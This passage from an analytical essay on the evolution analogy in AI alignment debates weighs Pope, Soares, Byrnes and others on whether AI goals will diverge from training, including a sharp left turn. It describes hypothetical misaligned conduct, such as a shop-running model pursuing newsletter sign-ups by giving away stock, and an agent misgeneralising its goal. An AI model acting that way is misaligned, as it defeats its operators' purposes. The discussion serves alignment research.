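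The source column is also in dispute. "Gene" can mean a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity that carries a trait, and peralice argues that only the second matters to natural selection. An animal that filled its cells with spare copies of its DNA would have no more offspring. Most people want a future with people like themselves in it, so by this measure humans are at least partly aligned with what evolution selected for. Another reader replied that humans have far more children than chance would produce and far fewer than they could have, and that either "aligned" or "misaligned" could describe this. That reader would probably call an AI with the same relationship to its training signal misaligned.

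The source row should therefore claim only what both sides accept, such as "people care about children and descendants, but few try to have as many as possible". That is enough for the weak conclusion, but defending the strong one would require saying how large the gap is, and there is no agreed scale for comparing it with a gap between an AI and its training signal.

### B: the genome in the place of code

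Byrnes preferred a different biological comparison, in which the human genome corresponds to the code that engineers write to train and run an AI. His example is an AI that plays Pac-Man. Within-lifetime learning corresponds to training, and the way an adult thinks and acts corresponds to the trained AI. The mapping leaves out evolution, which produced the genome, because engineers write the AI's code.

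In this mapping, liking ice cream is a success of training, whereas in mapping A it is a failure. A child eats some, finds it sweet and wants more. The sense of sweetness is part of an inborn reward system that evolved before ice cream existed, and the child learned to want what that system rewarded.

The modern environment changes too. Defenders of the evolution argument often describe ancestral life as training and modern life as deployment. Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an essay mainly about whether AI abilities will jump suddenly, objects that nobody learned on the savannah and then moved to a city with those lessons fixed. A modern person starts learning as a baby in the modern world. Pope contrasts two experiments:

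- Train a system in environment A, then give the same trained system inputs from environment B and see how it behaves.
- Train a system in environment A, train a fresh copy of it in environment B, and compare the two.

The argument about deployment needs the first experiment, but the difference between ancestral and modern humans is an example of the second. That difference shows that different training data can produce different goals, which few people would deny. An adult hunter-gatherer who moved to a modern city would be a better source for the first experiment, and we would want to know which of their old aims they kept.

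A defender can answer that the genome is what natural selection shaped, and that it has changed little since people lived on the savannah. If the genome is the trained system, ancestral life was its training and modern life is its deployment. Both descriptions fit the biology, but they differ on whether a trained model corresponds to a genome or to an adult. A trained model is full of learned knowledge, as an adult is, but it stays the same while new experience arrives, which makes it more like a genome.

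Pope considers within-lifetime learning much more informative than evolution about how an AI's values will turn out, but he doesn't claim that it makes people want reward itself. In an earlier essay, he imagined a button that would give someone the greatest possible reward but also do something terrible, such as kill a relative they love. Most people wouldn't press it, because their rewards taught them to care about particular people and things, and they keep caring about them when more reward is available elsewhere.

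This example supports the weak conclusion, since a process driven by reward has produced somebody who doesn't put reward first. But it counts against the strong one, because developers don't usually want a model to value its own reward. They want it to value whatever they were rewarding, much as the person who refuses to press the button values the things that were rewarded. If AI training works in the same way, a model's goals should be fairly close to what its developers rewarded.

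How reassuring that is depends on the rewards. A reader of Pope's earlier essay asked about a snake with human-level intelligence that grows up among people and goes to chemistry classes. The snake would probably learn to value quite different things than its classmates do, because its inborn rewards would be different. Human upbringing works on children whose inborn drives already suit life among other people. Byrnes expects AI developers to start with whatever reward is easy and obvious, then proceed by trial and error.

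Within-lifetime learning is also a poor match for pretraining. A child who betrays a friend may lose the friend, but a model that reads about a betrayal only has to predict the next word. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to being shut in a box and predicting conversations between aliens. They point out that a model can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk, and they think it can likewise predict what friendly people say without becoming friendly. Mapping B therefore works better for the later stage, when developers reward the model's own behaviour. To learn how much of a model's character comes from each stage, we would have to study AI training rather than biology.

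### C: a designer in the place of evolution

In the discussion that followed Soares's 2023 essay, one objection was that evolution shapes how minds learn and doesn't shape minds directly. Byrnes agreed that the evolution analogy wasn't useful here, but thought Soares's prediction was plausible and offered a different argument for it.

He imagined a designer called Ev, who lived on the savannah 100,000 years ago and wanted to make humans with high inclusive genetic fitness. Ev began with a powerful learning algorithm and then chose some innate drives. She wanted people to avoid injuries, so she made injuries painful. She wanted them to eat sugary food, so she put sweetness detectors on the tongue and made their signal rewarding, especially to someone hungry. After testing and adjusting the design on the savannah, she pressed "go" and didn't intervene again.

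Byrnes thinks much of what happened next would have surprised her. People came to care intensely about arbitrary things, such as particular tattoos and the position of Jupiter. Some disliked the drives she had given them and took drugs to change their appetite or attention. They also invented things she hadn't planned for. She gave them a taste for sugar, and they made ice cream and cola. Many now use the urge she gave them to explore their surroundings to explore imaginary worlds in video games, without leaving the house.

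In this mapping, Ev corresponds to the programmers, within-lifetime learning to training, and adult humans to the finished AIs. The 100,000 years correspond to a period in which AIs act on their own and invent new technology without detailed human knowledge or approval. The candidate inference is that even programmers who choose every drive carefully will be surprised by what their AIs eventually care about.

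Replacing evolution with Ev answers two objections to mapping A. The first, from peralice, is that evolution isn't a person and has no goals. Ev has a goal, as programmers do. The second is that evolution doesn't produce individual brains. Ev doesn't produce them directly either, but in this mapping the programmers don't directly produce the trained model. They write a learning algorithm and a reward, which training uses to produce it.

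Half of the source is fictional. Nobody designed the human drives for a purpose, so the story isn't evidence of how often careful designers are surprised. The real half is that people with much the same inborn drives as their ancestors developed astrology, diet drugs and video games, each of which would have been hard to predict from a list of those drives. The mapping is therefore decent evidence that simple rewards can have unexpected results in a world full of new options. It is much weaker evidence about how badly a designer's purpose will fail, because we have no record of an actual designer like Ev.

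It may also be critical that Ev never comes back, whereas developers can retrain or withdraw a model. Byrnes thinks some AIs will probably end up operating without that kind of supervision, and he means his inference to apply to them. The inference is much weaker for a model that its developers inspect and replace every few months.

The second difference is that human rewards continue throughout life. A person who tastes ice cream for the first time at 40 gets a reward and may start to want it. A language model with fixed weights can't acquire new preferences this way until developers train it again. Byrnes had a different kind of system in mind. In 2021 he argued that an AGI would probably keep learning while it worked, as people do, so that what it learned in the first half of a problem would be essential to the second half. The Ev story fits such a system quite well, but it fits a model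 with fixed weights only if something else does what continued learning would do.

### D: in-context learning in the place of a lifetime

Some people in this debate map evolution onto training the weights, and within-lifetime learning onto in-context learning, which is what the model picks up from the text of one conversation or task.

This mapping has an advantage over the other three because it has a counterpart for both kinds of learning in the source, evolution and learning within a lifetime. A model's weights stay fixed while it works, as an animal's genome does while it learns. Natural selection favours genomes whose owners do well after learning what they can, and training favours weights that do well after the model has read its context. Much of what a model learns is lost when the conversation ends, just as much of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Yudkowsky and Soares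 describe the same feature when they compare the language models of 2024 to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their earlier lives but not what somebody told them yesterday.

The counterpart of liking ice cream is an aim that the model adopts while it works. Suppose a company puts a model in charge of an online shop and tells it to increase profits. The model keeps notes and rereads them. Newsletter sign-ups come up so often in the notes that after some weeks the model is giving away stock to get more of them. Training didn't reward newsletter sign-ups, and nobody asked the model to give away stock for them. If this can happen, good behaviour in short tests is weak evidence about what a model will pursue in long tasks.

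The main objection is that a genome contains almost no knowledge of the world, while a trained model begins each task with most of the knowledge it will ever have. A baby has to learn nearly everything, so what it learns in its lifetime can shape much of what it wants. A model's context may only affect how it pursues aims that its weights already contain. In the shop example, the weights may have held a general tendency to increase whatever number the notes mention most. If so, the mistake came from training, and mapping A describes it better.

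Pope thinks the mismatch between human goals and fitness was a predictable result of having two levels of learning. Evolution adjusts the genome slightly once a generation, and between adjustments each brain learns constantly, without evolution correcting it. To reproduce this, an AI developer would have to create an inner learner whose own objective doesn't include human values, let it learn vastly more than the outer process does, and run it unsupervised. Pope thinks no sane developer would do that.

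This is a good objection to mapping A, because gradient descent corrects the weights after every batch. It is less decisive against mapping D. In-context learning appeared without anyone deliberately building it, in models that developers had trained to predict text. A model can also extend its thinking between corrections. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that Llama 3.1 405B takes about 500 consecutive steps to produce one piece of text, based on 126 layers with about four operations in each. But a model can write down an intermediate result, read it and continue from there, which makes the chain much longer without changing any weights. Longer tasks and saved notes therefore make a context more like a lifetime, though they don't show that new aims form there.

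### Disagreements about facts and about pairing

One way to classify these disputes is to ask whether they would continue if both sides knew exactly how AI training works.

| Question | What the dispute is about |
|---|---|
| Does adjusting weights directly instil a goal more accurately than selecting genes did? | a fact about AI training |
| Does gradient descent tend to produce sincere dispositions or large stores of separate patterns? | a fact about AI training |
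| Can in-context learning create new aims? | a fact about AI models |
| Will future AIs keep learning in use, and will anyone supervise them? | a fact about future systems and their developers |
| Do people want what evolution selected for? | partly a fact about people, partly how to define fitness |
| Is modern life deployment or a new training run? | the choice of counterpart |
| Does a trained model correspond to a genome or to an adult? | the choice of counterpart |
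| Does fitness correspond to the training score or to what developers hope for? | the choice of counterpart |

Some counterparts can still support a particular conclusion better than others, as the last row of the table shows most clearly. If fitness corresponds to the score, the evolution argument suggests that an AI won't want a good score, but most developers didn't intend it to want one. The worrying conclusion is that the AI won't want what its developers hope it will. To reach that conclusion, an arguer has to add either that the score captures what developers hope for, or that an AI which doesn't want the score won't want those things either.

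If fitness corresponds to the developers' hopes instead, mapping A leaves the score without a counterpart. Developers can reward the wrong behaviour by mistake because their score is separate from their hopes. Evolution has only fitness, which is how well genes spread, and nobody was hoping for anything else. Mapping C gives Ev both a purpose and a separate set of rewards, so it is the best of the four for arguing about badly chosen rewards, even though Ev is imaginary. Mapping A is better suited to the worry that a model will end up with the wrong goal even when the score is right. But for that purpose its central row, which pairs selecting genes with setting weights, is still neutral, and the strong conclusion depends on whether that pairing holds.

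## How much a mapped source should change a belief about AI

People who agree on a mapping can still disagree about how much it should change their minds. The clearest example in the evolution analogy concerns speed. Humans went from being one ape among several to dominating the planet in very little evolutionary time, and people disagree about whether that makes a similar jump in AI more likely.

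In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities begin to extend far beyond its training, into fields like physics and bioengineering, until it could threaten the whole world more or less alone. He predicts that whatever made it behave well in training won't extend with them. His evidence is human evolution, which he calls "the one real example" of intelligence being developed. Natural selection worked on apes continuously, yet the humans it produced soon flew faster, higher and with more cargo than any other animal, and they reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

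The prediction has two parts, a jump in ability and a failure of alignment. Humanity's rapid rise is evidence about the jump. The evidence about the alignment failure is what people ended up wanting, which the four mappings above already cover.

### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Soares mentions the objection that humans owe their success to culture, but he doesn't answer it in that essay. Pope built an argument on it in the essay discussed earlier, better known as *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

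Pope starts from the fact that an animal learns throughout its life and loses nearly all of it at death. The next generation inherits only a slightly different mix of genes. Humans, however, pass some of what they learn to their children and neighbours. On this account, brains had been improving gradually for a long time, but these improvements made little difference until culture let what individuals learned accumulate.

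He supports this with a rough calculation. Suppose a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365.25 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

If only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns survives in its culture, culture still gets about 126,000 updates for every one that evolution gets. Pope rounds this and says that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

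The calculation assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as one evolutionary update. Pope thinks it is probably worth more, because brains seem to have the better learning method. But the two are hard to compare, because a brain update might record where somebody left a knife, while a generation of selection acts on all the genes in a population. If a brain update is worth *v* evolutionary updates, culture's advantage is 126,000 × *v*. At *v* = 1/1,000 the advantage is 126, and at about *v* = 1/126,000 it disappears. The fraction that survives is also a guess.

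Pope's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. People went from the first farms to the moon in about 12,000 years, or 600 generations of 20 years, and their genes changed little in that time. Culture is much faster than evolution, and the calculation adds a possible reason, which is that brains were already learning a great deal but evolution didn't pass on what they learned.

AI developers don't throw away learning on that scale. They spend most of their computing power on one large training run, instead of running billions of learning steps, deleting the learner and then making one small change to its design. They do usually train each new model from scratch, but Pope points out that each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the last. If the multiple is *k*, all the earlier models together used

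1/*k* + 1/*k*² + 1/*k*³ + … = 1/(*k* − 1)

of what the new one uses. With *k* = 3, that is a half. Even if developers could recover everything they spent on the earlier models, it would be like having 50% more computing power, which is useful but nothing like a factor of 100,000.

Pope thinks AI progress could still speed up sharply if AI systems do much of the research on AI, as they have begun to do, or if they seek out their own training data. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would put to use so much learning that had previously been wasted.

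### The exploding cars

Pope illustrates his argument with a story about carmakers. They have built prototypes that can't yet carry as much as one strong person, and somebody warns that more powerful cars will tend to explode. None of the prototypes has exploded, but cars from an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. The carmakers investigate and find that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and used armed landmines as hubcaps. Once they know this, they have nothing to learn from the explosions, even though they are also trying to build powerful cars.

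Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objects that there would be plenty to learn from a car company that used landmines as hubcaps. If that company had dominated the market and built the world's best cars, its choice of hubcaps would be a reason to doubt whether companies in general notice obvious dangers.

Pope answered in a long comment under Mowshowitz's post. He wrote that Mowshowitz was assuming a cause common to the clowns and ordinary carmakers, and that the story was meant to exclude one. His general rule for learning from a source has four steps:

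1. Build a causal model of the source and another of the target.
2. Use what happened in the source to update the factors in its model.
3. Carry those updates over only for factors that also appear in the target's model.
4. Work out what the target's model now predicts.

The degree of resemblance between the two cases doesn't matter here. Pope accepts that evolution and AI development share some factors. In both, for example, a better learning process that runs for longer makes more progress. This factor predicts that progress will continue roughly as before in the AI model, but that it will suddenly accelerate in the evolution model once culture starts to preserve what brains learn. Observing the acceleration therefore gives us no reason to change our estimate of the shared factor, so there is no update to carry over to AI.

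Other sources can pass the same test. Pope's example is the human brain, which learns from far less data than GPT-4 did. The brain shows that much more data-efficient ways of learning exist. This tells us something about AI because data efficiency matters in both models.

The rule is right in principle and stricter than the usual practice of listing similarities. Its main drawback is that it requires a causal model of the target, and nobody has a reliable one for AI systems that don't exist yet. People can also disagree about which factors belong in a model as new systems appear. In comments under Pope's essay, one reader asked whether the analogy applied again to models that reason at great length before answering, since so much now happens between updates. Another replied that training can adjust a model in response to the contents of its reasoning, whereas evolution can't encode what an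 animal saw in its offspring's genes.

### Disputes about the cause

Pope concludes that if we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI development, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts of how fast AI will develop. Jan Kulveit, who also writes about AI alignment, argues that we don't understand the cause well enough.

Kulveit points out that animals pass things on in many ways besides genes. Parents teach, offspring imitate, mothers' hormones affect the young before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of the neurons fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal do so, which Kulveit takes as a sign of a large capacity for imitation. If evolution has produced so many ways around the genetic bottleneck, it would be surprising if such an enormous gain had gone unused.

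Pope replied that these channels are full. A young animal that learns from its mother which plants to eat has a head start, but its own young get only the same head start, whereas in humans it grows with each generation. Kulveit doubts that the channels are full, since monkeys could apparently copy much more than they do. Perhaps there wasn't much worth copying. He imagines a world in which repeating a particular string of 128 bits casts a spell that makes an ancestor 50% fitter. Every animal there might be able to pass on 128 bits, but this would make no difference until one of them found the right string.

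If early humans lacked capacity, AI developers have already solved the problem, because they can copy a model's weights perfectly. If early humans instead lacked a particular invention, such as symbolic language, AI systems might also be missing one and might find it suddenly. Kulveit, who says he isn't a specialist in human evolution, doesn't claim to know which explanation is right. He is also sceptical of people who draw strong conclusions from the human case about sudden jumps, so his objection weakens Pope's argument but does little to restore Soares's.

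Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, suggests that the missing piece might be the ability to select the ideas that make sense and keep building on them. Science advances because people do this as well as pass ideas on, and Byrnes thinks Pope explained only the passing on. The public models of January 2025 could pass on ideas too, but whatever a model worked out in one conversation left its permanent knowledge unchanged. An AI that could also select and build on its own ideas might go far beyond human knowledge, as people today have gone far beyond the ancient Egyptians. Byrnes would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years. In the terms of Pope's rule, Byrnes is proposing a different shared factor, and whether it is still missing has to be checked again for each generation of models.

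Mowshowitz also thinks the cause of the human jump has a counterpart in AI. He compares AI systems that do AI research with people who work out how to teach other people, which is part of how culture grew. Pope sees little similarity between the two. He sees a moderate similarity between culture and AI systems that collect their own training data, but says there is no comparable amount of wasted learning for them to put to use.

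### The same dispute in numbers

Pope's comment states the disagreement in terms of probabilities, and it is easier to follow with numbers. Let G be the hypothesis that general causes, at work in AI development as well as in evolution, tend to produce sudden jumps in ability. Let H be the fact that humans had such a jump. By Bayes' rule,

P(G | H) = P(H | G) × P(G) / [P(H | G) × P(G) + P(H | not G) × P(not G)]

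According to Pope, Soares thinks the human jump was almost certain if G is true and very unlikely if G is false. Pope thinks the jump was almost certain even if G is false, because culture would have caused it.

All the numbers that follow are illustrative, and none of the people in the dispute has proposed them. Suppose G has a prior probability of 0.2, and the human jump had a probability of 0.95 if G is true. Suppose also that a jump in AI has a probability of 0.7 if G is true and 0.1 if it is false. Before we consider the human case, the probability of a jump in AI is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.22. Afterwards, it depends on how likely the human jump was without general causes:

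| P(H \| not G) | P(G \| H) | Probability of a jump in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (close to Soares's view) | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 (close to Pope's view) | 0.20 | 0.22 |

For the first row, P(G | H) is 0.19/(0.19 + 0.04), or 0.83, and the probability of a jump in AI is 0.7 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.17, or 0.60. Everyone in the table starts from the same prior and accepts the same fact about humans, and they disagree only about how surprising that fact would be if there were no general causes.

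The middle row describes somebody who is unsure about Pope's explanation. Suppose that, if G is false, there is a probability *c* that culture made the human jump nearly inevitable in the way he describes. The jump had a probability of 0.95 if culture did this and 0.05 if it did not. Then P(H | not G) is 0.05 + 0.9*c*, which is 0.5 when *c* is 0.5. Kulveit's criticisms are reasons to lower *c*. At *c* = 0.25, the probability of a jump in AI rises to 0.38, well above Pope's figure and well below Soares's.

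Mowshowitz argues more generally that the human case must count for something. If civilisation had taken millions of years to develop, with steady gains throughout, and people had consciously tried to spread their genes, he thinks it would be crazy not to revise our expectations about AI. But if the absence of a jump would have been evidence against G, the jump that occurred must be evidence for it.

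This is correct, but the two updates needn't be the same size. Pope replied that the imagined world is nearly impossible and would break almost all his models of how learning processes gain abilities. Suppose he gave that world a probability of 0.05, and living in it would have lowered his probability for G from 0.2 to zero. Then seeing the human jump should have raised his probability for G only to 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. So "no evidence" is too strong, but someone who accepts Pope's explanation can still say there is hardly any.

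The other numbers also matter. Soares has a separate argument for G, which is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie facts about counting apples. Someone who finds this persuasive might give G a starting probability of 0.6. Even if they accepted everything Pope says about culture, their probability of a jump in AI would be 0.46. The 0.1 is also open to dispute, because it has to include routes to a jump unrelated to evolution, such as AI systems speeding up AI research. If we raise it to 0.5, the three results become 0.67, 0.56 and 0.54, and the argument about human evolution hardly matters.

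A sharp left turn requires alignment to fail as well as a jump, so each of these probabilities must be multiplied by the probability that alignment fails given a jump. If that were 0.5, the 0.60 in the first row would become 0.30. Pope expects alignment methods to survive a jump fairly well. He lists eight methods and eleven recent advances in AI, and doesn't expect any of the advances to ruin any of the methods. Mowshowitz objects that all of these examples come from systems of roughly similar ability, while the sharp left turn is a prediction about what happens when ability increases greatly.

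The prior is also hard to set, because it should be the probability someone would give to G without knowing about humanity's rise, and everybody knows about it. Anyone who arrived at 0.2 partly by thinking about human history, and then updates on that history, has counted it twice.

### Learning about black holes from fluids

Bartha has argued that ordinary analogical arguments cannot confirm anything in the Bayesian sense, because the facts they cite are already part of what we know. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues think that experiments on the source can avoid the problem because they produce new evidence (*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, 2016).

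Their example is from physics. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should emit radiation, but far too faintly to detect from Earth. In 1981 William Unruh proposed looking for something similar in a fluid. If water drained from a bath faster than sound travels through water, sound couldn't get back up from where the flow was that fast, much as light can't escape from a black hole. The equations for the sound have the same form as those for light near a black hole, and they predict a counterpart of Hawking's radiation. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting this counterpart in an extremely cold gas.

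Dardashti and colleagues accept that matching equations aren't enough. If the assumptions behind the two models are independent, success with the gas leaves the probability of the black-hole model unchanged. They therefore add a shared factor, X. Both derivations involve waves so short that the underlying theory may not apply to them, and X is the claim that the unknown physics at those scales makes little difference to the radiation. There are theoretical arguments for X, but it isn't certain. Evidence from the gas makes X more likely, which in turn makes the black-hole model more likely.

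If M is the adequacy of the black-hole model and E is the result with the gas, their formula for the size of the update simplifies to

P(M | E) − P(M) = [P(M | X) − P(M | not X)] × [P(X | E) − P(X)]

The first bracket is how much the shared factor matters to the target, and the second is how much we learned about that factor from the source. The AI example has the same structure, with G in place of X. In the first row of the table, the update is (0.7 − 0.1) × (0.83 − 0.20), or about 0.38, which raises the belief from 0.22 to 0.60.

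A shared factor therefore can't transmit much support if we are already nearly sure of it. Black holes and fluids both exist in three-dimensional space, and evolution and AI both obey the laws of physics, but we learn nothing from either fact. *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (Thébault 2016) cites this analysis as showing that experiments in a variety of materials can increase the support very quickly. Dardashti and colleagues also show that the support levels off as sources are added, because the most we can learn is that X is true. In one of their examples, most of the possible gain comes from the first three or four experiments.

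In the AI example, the limit is 0.7, the probability of a jump if G is certain. Someone in the middle row would need four independent cases as informative as the human one to move from 0.22 to 0.56. But there has been only one human jump, and describing it in different ways doesn't add independent cases.

### The link to the target

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, object that this analysis assumes what it needs to prove. The experiments show that anything the theory accurately describes will radiate, but not whether the theory accurately describes black holes, which was the original question. By making M depend on X, Dardashti and colleagues assume that black holes are relevantly like the fluids. More laboratory work would then keep raising our confidence about black holes, even if we never observed one.

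Crowther and colleagues compare this to a dispute about consciousness. A functionalist assigns a probability of 0.75 to the claim that anything with the right organisation is conscious, and a dualist assigns it 0.01. Both then observe thousands of conscious humans. If each observation counts in favour of the claim, the dualist must become more confident that the population of China, taken as a single system, could be conscious. The dualist will reasonably object that observing individual humans doesn't address that question.

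Bartha (2022), in *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, makes a similar point with coins. Somebody tosses a coin out of sight. If it lands heads, they put a heads-biased coin in each of two boxes, and if it lands tails, they put a tails-biased coin in each. They take one box away, and we toss the coin from the other. Suppose the first toss is fair and a biased coin lands on its favoured side three times in four. If our toss comes up heads, the probability that the missing box holds a heads-biased coin rises from 0.5 to 0.75. It rises only because one toss decided the contents of both boxes. If each box had been filled by a separate toss, the probability would still be 0.5.

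In the AI example, the link between the boxes is the difference between 0.7 and 0.1. If a jump in AI had a probability of 0.22 whether or not G is true, all three rows of the table would end at 0.22, however much we learned about G from human history. Soares therefore needs to show that the human jump is good evidence of general causes and that those causes make a jump in AI more likely. Evidence about early humans bears mainly on the first claim, and the second needs evidence about AI.

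Analogue evidence can still be useful to someone with independent grounds for the link between the analogue and its target, and Bartha thinks general theory might provide such grounds even for black holes. In medicine, researchers can sometimes build the link themselves. Spinal muscular atrophy is a human disease caused by faults in a gene for which people have a partial backup. Mice have no backup, so a mouse with two faulty copies of the gene dies before birth, while a mouse with one good copy stays healthy. Researchers therefore delete one copy and alter the other to resemble the human backup gene, which gives them mice that develop the disease. They can check the match because they can also study human patients.

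Bartha's example of the strongest kind of support is William Froude's nineteenth-century work on model ships. Froude found that two hulls of the same shape behave comparably when *v*/√(*lg*) is the same for both, where *v* is speed, *l* is length and *g* is the strength of gravity. Wave resistance is then proportional to the cube of the length. A model one twenty-fifth as long as a ship should therefore travel at a fifth of the ship's speed, and the ship's wave resistance will be 25³, or 15,625, times the model's. Engineers can rely on this relation because people have tested it on both models and full-size ships.

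Pope quotes OpenAI's report that it predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. This is better evidence about the next model than anything in human prehistory, because the relation between small and large models was observed in AI systems themselves. But a sharp left turn would be a break in such relations, so their success so far is only moderate evidence against one.

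## Turning the open rows into tests

The one open row in Franklin's comparison of lightning with laboratory electricity was whether pointed metal would attract lightning too. Several of his twelve similarities did little to show what lightning was. Many people at the time thought it was an explosion of inflammable vapours, and an explosion would also produce light, a loud crack, fire and a smell of sulphur. The open row was more useful because the two theories predicted different answers.

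In 1750 Franklin described an experiment in which a man would stand on an insulated platform in a sentry box on a high tower, with a pointed iron rod rising 20 or 30 feet from the platform. If storm clouds carry electricity, the rod should draw some down and give off sparks, which there would be no reason to expect if lightning were burning vapour. French experimenters put up a similar rod at Marly, near Paris, and drew sparks from it during a storm in May 1752.

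The comparison of atoms with tuning forks also led to a test, but the result was harder to interpret. Many vibrating bodies produce frequencies that are whole-number multiples of a lowest one, so physicists looked for whole-number ratios among the frequencies of spectral lines. In 1871 George Johnstone Stoney found that three of hydrogen's four bright visible lines have frequencies in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32. But any set of frequencies will fit some whole numbers if the numbers can be large enough. In 1881 Arthur Schuster calculated how many such ratios chance alone would produce, and simple ratios were no more common in the crowded spectrum of iron than chance predicted.

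Johann Balmer found the actual pattern in 1885. The frequencies of the four hydrogen lines are proportional to 1/4 − 1/*n*², with *n* equal to 3, 4, 5 and 6. Multiplied by 144, these values are 20, 27, 30.24 and 32. Stoney's ratio was real, but it arose because 144 is divisible by the squares of 3, 4 and 6. The line he left out, at *n* = 5, doesn't fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show how an analogy can both guide and limit a research programme before breaking down.

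### From a neutral row to a prediction

Anyone who wants to test a neutral row in an AI mapping can use Franklin and Schuster's method. The tester names the cause they think operates in both source and target, picks an AI system in which the conditions for that cause hold, and writes down what they expect to observe and what someone with a rival mapping would expect. If both expect the same thing, the observation has a likelihood ratio of one between the two mappings and can't help settle the disagreement.

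The online-shop example fits two mappings. On mapping D, the model developed its tendency to focus on newsletter sign-ups during the task, and on mapping A, the tendency was already in its weights. An experimenter could run many copies of one model, with its weights fixed, in two kinds of simulated shop. In one, sign-ups lead to extra sales for a few weeks and then stop doing so, and in the other, they never do. The notes mention sign-ups equally often in both.

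If the model acquires aims from experience, it should keep paying for sign-ups mainly in the first kind of shop. If the tendency was in the weights all along, the model should pay for them about equally in both. It might also stop paying in both, in which case the row becomes negative for that model. The experimenter also has to rule out that the model keeps paying because it still believes sign-ups bring in sales. The notes should therefore state clearly that sign-ups no longer do, and the model should be able to report this when asked.

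### Does the evolution analogy predict anything except doom?

In the discussion under Soares's 2023 essay, a critic asked whether comparing AI with evolution has any predictive power apart from predicting doom. The critic pointed out that it can't even distinguish Adam from AdamW, two widely used versions of gradient descent. A defender answered with a list of facts that hold in both evolution and machine learning, including these:

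- *Overfitting.* A model can fit its training examples too closely and do badly on others, and a species can adapt to one niche and do badly outside it.
- *Catastrophic forgetting.* A model that learns task A and then task B often loses its ability at A, and a species that moves to a new environment often loses structures that were useful in the old one.
- *An optimal learning rate.* Training works best at a middling step size, and evolution works best at a middling mutation rate.
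- *Adversarial arms races.* Some input will fool most models, and some chemical will poison most organisms. Training against attacks makes models more robust but usually worse overall, much as bacteria that resist antibiotics tend to lose out when there are no antibiotics.

The critic replied that fitting facts afterwards is questionable evidence of predictive power. Everyone in the discussion already knew that networks overfit and forget. The critic thought the brain had a better record as a source, because engineers had taken convolutional networks and the replay of stored experiences from it, while the critic knew of no advance that had come from evolution. The defender answered that evolution may predict only general facts, which nobody publishes as inventions. That may well be true, but the answer gives no example of a prediction made in advance.

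The optimal learning rate is the easiest item to check, because a model with one weight is enough. Suppose the loss is *L*(*w*) = ½*aw*², so that the slope is *aw* and each update with learning rate η turns *w* into (1 − η*a*)*w*. If η is tiny, progress is slow; if it is 1/*a*, the weight reaches the minimum in one step; and if it is above 2/*a*, every step overshoots by more than the last. A best value in the middle therefore follows from moving downhill in steps. Someone who knew only about mutation rates could have guessed this, so the analogy has a little predictive value, but we can't infer from it what kind of system the steps will produce.

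The critic then pointed out that engineers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, and knew of nothing similar in evolution. The defender thought somebody clever could have predicted this too, because more complex organisms generally have lower mutation rates per letter of DNA. By analogy, the learning rate should fall as a model becomes more complex. To test this, the defender asked whether a falling rate is still best when complexity doesn't increase.

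It is, at least in the example above. Real training estimates the slope from a random batch of examples, so the estimate has some error, with variance σ². At a constant learning rate the weight never settles. It keeps wandering around the minimum with variance

ησ² / (*a*(2 − η*a*))

With *a* and σ both equal to 1, this is 0.33 when η is 0.5 and 0.026 when η is 0.05. Large steps bring the weight close to the minimum quickly and small steps then keep it there, so a falling rate beats a constant one even though the model has a single weight throughout. Growing complexity might still matter in large networks, but we don't need it to explain the usual practice.

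Catastrophic forgetting is a more interesting item because its source, the loss of sight common in cave fish, has more than one possible cause. Selection may no longer remove mutations that damage an eye once the eye is useless, or it may favour fish without eyes because eyes use energy. Networks usually forget task A for a different reason, which is that training on task B changes many of the weights A depends on to suit B. Plain gradient descent doesn't change a weight that has no effect on B, because its gradient is zero, whereas mutations continue to damage a useless eye.

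The causes lead to different predictions about when forgetting happens. If unused abilities decay through something like mutation, forgetting should continue long after the network has mastered B. If learning B overwrites A, most of the forgetting should happen while the network is still improving at B.

This does distinguish Adam from AdamW. Unlike basic Adam, AdamW as normally used also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not the weight affects the loss. If each step takes off one part in 10,000, a weight that B doesn't use falls to about 37% of its value in 10,000 steps. That is a fair counterpart to the decay of useless eyes in fish. But finding it requires knowing how AdamW works, and anyone who knows that can predict the weight's decay without the analogy.

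This is roughly the critic's point that a fairly small amount of direct knowledge of deep learning makes the analogy redundant. For the mechanics of training, that seems right. Another participant thought it very unclear whether people know enough detail yet, and recalled that the analogy was originally meant to show only that selecting hard for success at X needn't produce something that wants X. People have much less direct knowledge of this, so it is better to use the analogy to test what aims a model acquires than to add more items to the list. The simplest tests are experiments on goal misgeneralisation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts one in which an agent got its reward from a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

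### An equation that holds in both columns

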